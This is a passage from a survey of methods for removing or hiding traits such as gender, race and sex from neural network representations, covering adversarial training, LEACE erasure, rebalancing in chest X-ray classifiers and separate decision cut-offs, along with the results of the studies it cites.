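The last result comes from a simple model that received only the average amounts of red, green and blue in each picture. Meister and colleagues think it succeeded because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appeared close up and had lighter skin. A model given only a list of the labelled objects in each picture reached an AUC of 0.75. Even when the list covered just ten of COCO's 80 object types, chosen at random, the AUC was 0.58. The researchers found similar traces in a second collection, Open Images, and in versions of the data with equal numbers of women and men.

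Meister and colleagues acknowledge that an activity classifier may ignore most of these cues and that the traces need not be harmful. But the results explain why it is hard to hide gender by covering people up. When Wang and colleagues blacked out the faces in imSitu, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 76.9% to 75.7%. Covering the whole person reduced it to 63.1%, but the rectangles also hid much of what the person was doing, and the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false labels, fell from 40.1 to 22.8.

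### Training a network to hide the trait

In adversarial training, the network learns its task while trying to defeat an opponent. The encoder E and the classifier C work as before, and a third part, the discriminator D, tries to predict the sensitive trait from the representation. D adjusts its weights to make its own loss, L(trait), as small as possible. Meanwhile E and C adjust theirs to minimise

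L(label) − γ · L(trait).

The minus sign trains the encoder to make the discriminator fail, and γ sets the weight of this goal relative to the task. In practice, a program can do this by reversing the sign of the corrections as they pass from the discriminator back to the encoder. If the discriminator detects race in some direction of the representation, the next update to the encoder weakens that direction. The discriminator is then trained to detect race in other directions, and the process repeats.

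Wang and colleagues applied adversarial training to the last convolutional layer of their imSitu classifier. The attacker's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 62.7%, while the F1 score fell only from 40.1 to 37.9. With adversarial training on the balanced data, the attacker's accuracy was 57.5%, not far above the 54.0% it could achieve with the true labels. The network could therefore do without much of the information about the trait that remained after balancing, though the F1 score in this case was only 30.4.

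Meister and colleagues examined a version of the method that blacks out parts of the picture before it reaches the classifier. Of the pixels removed, 76.8% were in the background, and they conclude that the method removes more of the scene than of the person. That is true of the total number of pixels, but a person filled only 13% to 18% of a picture on average, so the method probably removed a larger share of each person than of the background.

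Song and Shmatikov tested adversarial training on the classifiers whose representations they had probed for traits unrelated to the label. In the gender classifier, the probe's accuracy for race fell from 62.2% to 53.3%, while accuracy for gender barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.2%. Always guessing the most common race would have been right 42.5% of the time, so the probe kept about half of its advantage over guessing. Without an untrained network for comparison, it is unclear whether any of the remaining advantage came from what the classifier had learned.

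Other classifiers did worse. In the one that predicted the age of a tweet's author, the probe's accuracy for the author's identity fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%, while the classifier's accuracy for age fell from 76.2% to 58.0%. Raising γ hurt the main task further in this classifier and in a gender classifier trained on celebrities, with little or no gain in privacy. In the classifier trained on UTKFace faces, raising γ made race easier to infer. Song and Shmatikov suspect that the discriminator's part of the objective had begun to dominate the training. They were also able to recover some of the hidden information.

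The method can't target a trait that doesn't vary in the training data. If all the faces are of one race, the discriminator can always predict that race and be right. Its loss is then close to zero whatever the encoder does, so the encoder receives no useful correction. Yet the probes identified race almost as well in gender classifiers trained on a single race as in one trained on all races.

Panwar and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by giving the discriminator random labels in place of a named trait. Their network learns to recognise shapes while making the random labels hard to predict. These labels are meant to stand in for any task the network might be misused for. They report that this brought the probes' overall results closer to chance. But random labels have no connection with race or any other trait, and a discriminator can learn them only by memorising individual pictures.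 Training therefore pushes the encoder to make pictures harder to tell apart in general, which may leave information about a particular trait intact.

### Erasing a direction after training

Other methods leave the network unchanged and edit the representations it produces. The best-known linear method is *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict the trait better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. Equal averages are enough because, for the usual losses, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average representation. When the averages are equal, the classifier gives them all the same score, so it can do no better than if it gave everyone that score.

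To make the groups' averages equal, the method rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction in which the groups differ, and then undoes the rescaling. Among all linear edits that provide the guarantee, this one changes the representations least. For a trait with two values, it removes only one direction, even if the representation has hundreds of numbers.

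The paper tests this on the occupation task with online biographies. The representations came from BERT, a pretrained language model, so the classifiers are single-task only in a loose sense. The erasure reduced the typical difference between women and men in the rate of correct labels from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the erased representations, the difference rose to 0.158. The new classifier relied on other cues that reproduced much of the difference, although no linear probe could detect gender across the biographies as a whole.

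*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) shows why something like this has to happen. In the cooking example, two thirds of the pictures of women show cooking, compared with one third of the pictures of men. If cooking raises a picture's score by 3 points for both groups, it adds 2 points to the women's average and 1 point to the men's. Linear erasure requires the two averages to be equal, so men must score 1 point higher than women doing the same thing. (The alternative is to separate cooking from other activities less sharply for women than for men.) Anyone who knows whether a picture shows cooking can then use the score to guess the person's gender.

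He and colleagues prove that, when a label and a trait are associated, linear erasure across the whole population must either leave the trait linearly readable among people with the same label or destroy the linear information about the label. In tests on four general-purpose image models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, the trait remained readable among people with the same label in every model. The gap between this result and that of an ordinary probe, which ignores the labels, was wider when the association was stronger.

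They found the same in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where the label was a collapsed lung and the trait was a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without one, so the diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUC of about 0.89. After erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker with only the representations predicted it less well overall than the diagnosis alone did.

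The researchers propose equalising the averages separately within each label, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary erasure. This method deliberately leaves the association between label and trait in place. It suits a hospital that wants to reveal only the diagnosis, but not a developer who considers the association itself the problem.

None of these guarantees cover nonlinear probes, but some methods aim to defeat those too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports an edit that reduced probes for gender in word vectors to nearly random accuracy, though another kind of probe might still find the information. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) offer a guarantee for an ideal case. They train an encoder to produce a representation that is independent of the trait, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation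 and the trait. If both succeed perfectly, the representation contains everything in the original except the trait.

The proof assumes that the trait is unrelated to everything worth keeping. Social associations violate this assumption by definition. If women cook more often than men in the data, keeping all the information about cooking means keeping some about gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and find in a simulation that weak associations do little harm.

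### Rebalancing and separation in chest X-rays

The clearest success is in Müller and Berens (2026), *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert chest X-rays, using a training set selected so that diagnosis and sex matched in 95% of cases. The networks started from random weights, but they were also trained to predict sex, using labels that a single-task classifier is not given.

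The researchers trained networks that split their representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for sex. One correction, rebalancing, repeated the rare combinations of diagnosis and sex until they were as common as the others. Another penalised the network if the two parts were related, measured by distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which uses a single undivided representation. They tested the networks on the usual CheXpert test images and on a selection in which the link between sex and diagnosis was reversed. They also tested how well sex could be predicted from the part used for the diagnosis, where 50% is chance.

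| Correction | AUC, usual test | AUC, link reversed | Sex predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

Without a correction, the network did slightly worse than chance when the link between sex and diagnosis was reversed, so it must have relied heavily on sex. Rebalancing alone removed most of that reliance. Adding the distance penalty hid sex almost completely but improved the diagnosis by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. Adversarial training left sex about as readable as rebalancing did, yet that network did much worse on the reversed test, so again we can infer little about how much a network uses sex from how strongly it encodes it.

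Rebalancing worked far better in Müller and Berens's study than Wang and colleagues' results would suggest, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested whether gender could still be detected in the scores, while Müller and Berens tested whether the diagnoses stayed accurate when the link changed. Müller and Berens also created most of the link themselves by choosing which patients to include, so they knew what to correct. They warn that removing one known shortcut may lead a network to rely on another.

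### Equal outcomes for unequal descriptions

A developer can also leave the representation as it is and correct the decisions. Suppose an occupation classifier recognises a smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons. A lower cut-off for women can make the two rates equal. But the women who gain are those just below the old cut-off, and the order among women stays the same. If the classifier gave higher scores to women whose biographies resemble men's, it still does.

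In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) measured this in classifiers trained on the online biographies. They first trained a separate model to estimate whether a biography described a woman or a man from its wording, with pronouns removed. They weighted the data so that this model couldn't rely on occupation alone. Its classification of words as feminine or masculine largely matched people's ratings (a correlation of 0.68).

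Next they looked only at women. For each occupation, they correlated the classifier's score for the correct occupation with how feminine the biography's wording was. A negative correlation among surgeons would mean that the classifier gives female surgeons a higher score for "surgeon" when their biographies read more like men's. They then tested whether these correlations were higher in occupations with a larger share of women, using all 28 occupations. A result of 1 would mean that masculine wording helps women most in the most male-dominated occupations and feminine wording helps them most in the most female-dominated ones.

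| Text representation | Correction | Gap between women and men | Link with gendered wording | Link without job-related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word counts | separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| word counts | adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| word vectors | separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| word vectors | adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT | separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

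Separate cut-offs completely closed the gap in correct labels but did not change the link with wording. Adversarial training weakened the link but left the largest gaps of any correction the researchers tried with these two representations. Either method could therefore look successful if a developer reported only one of the two measures.

Some of the link comes from words that are relevant to the job. For example, "computer" is slightly masculine in these data, but it is also a good reason to classify someone as a software engineer. In the last column, Cheng and colleagues therefore left out words that were more common in an occupation among both women and men. The link remained for the classifiers based on word counts and word vectors but disappeared for BERT. The word-count classifier had no pretraining, so this is evidence that a strictly single-task model can learn to favour a gendered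 way of writing from biographies and job labels alone.

The figures measure how regularly the pattern follows the share of women in an occupation. They don't show how many women this affects, and a very regular pattern can consist of small differences. The association is also closely tied to the task, because it concerns how people in particular jobs tend to be described.

### When an encoded trait does no harm

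If hiding a trait completely is so difficult, developers may do better to accept that it stays in the representation and make sure that decisions don't depend on it. Song and Shmatikov similarly advise regulators to focus on how people apply models, since a model may always be able to recognise more than its task requires. Meister and colleagues recommend methods that account for group differences rather than trying to make a model blind to gender. The X-ray results support this approach, because the rebalanced network still encoded sex but diagnosed patients nearly as well when the link was reversed.

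This reply holds only for decisions that someone has tested. Equal error rates are not enough, because a classifier can treat women and men equally on average while favouring women who are described like men, as the biographies show. The test has to vary the cues that go with the trait, including wording, clothes and surroundings, and should include cases where the usual link is absent or reversed.

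The reply also holds only for the final layer that was tested. In the *LEACE* experiment, refitting that layer nearly doubled the gap between women and men, even though the representations stayed the same. A harmless X-ray classifier could likewise start using sex or race when a hospital adapts it to its own patients. And if the developer shares the representations, others can still infer the trait from them, even if the classifier's decisions are fair.

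Learned associations are harder to prevent when the labels contain the raters' attitudes. If raters mark down texts about a governing party, balancing the number of texts about each party doesn't help. Hiding the party from the model could help, but it would also make the model less accurate at predicting the raters' scores, so the developer might reject the correction.
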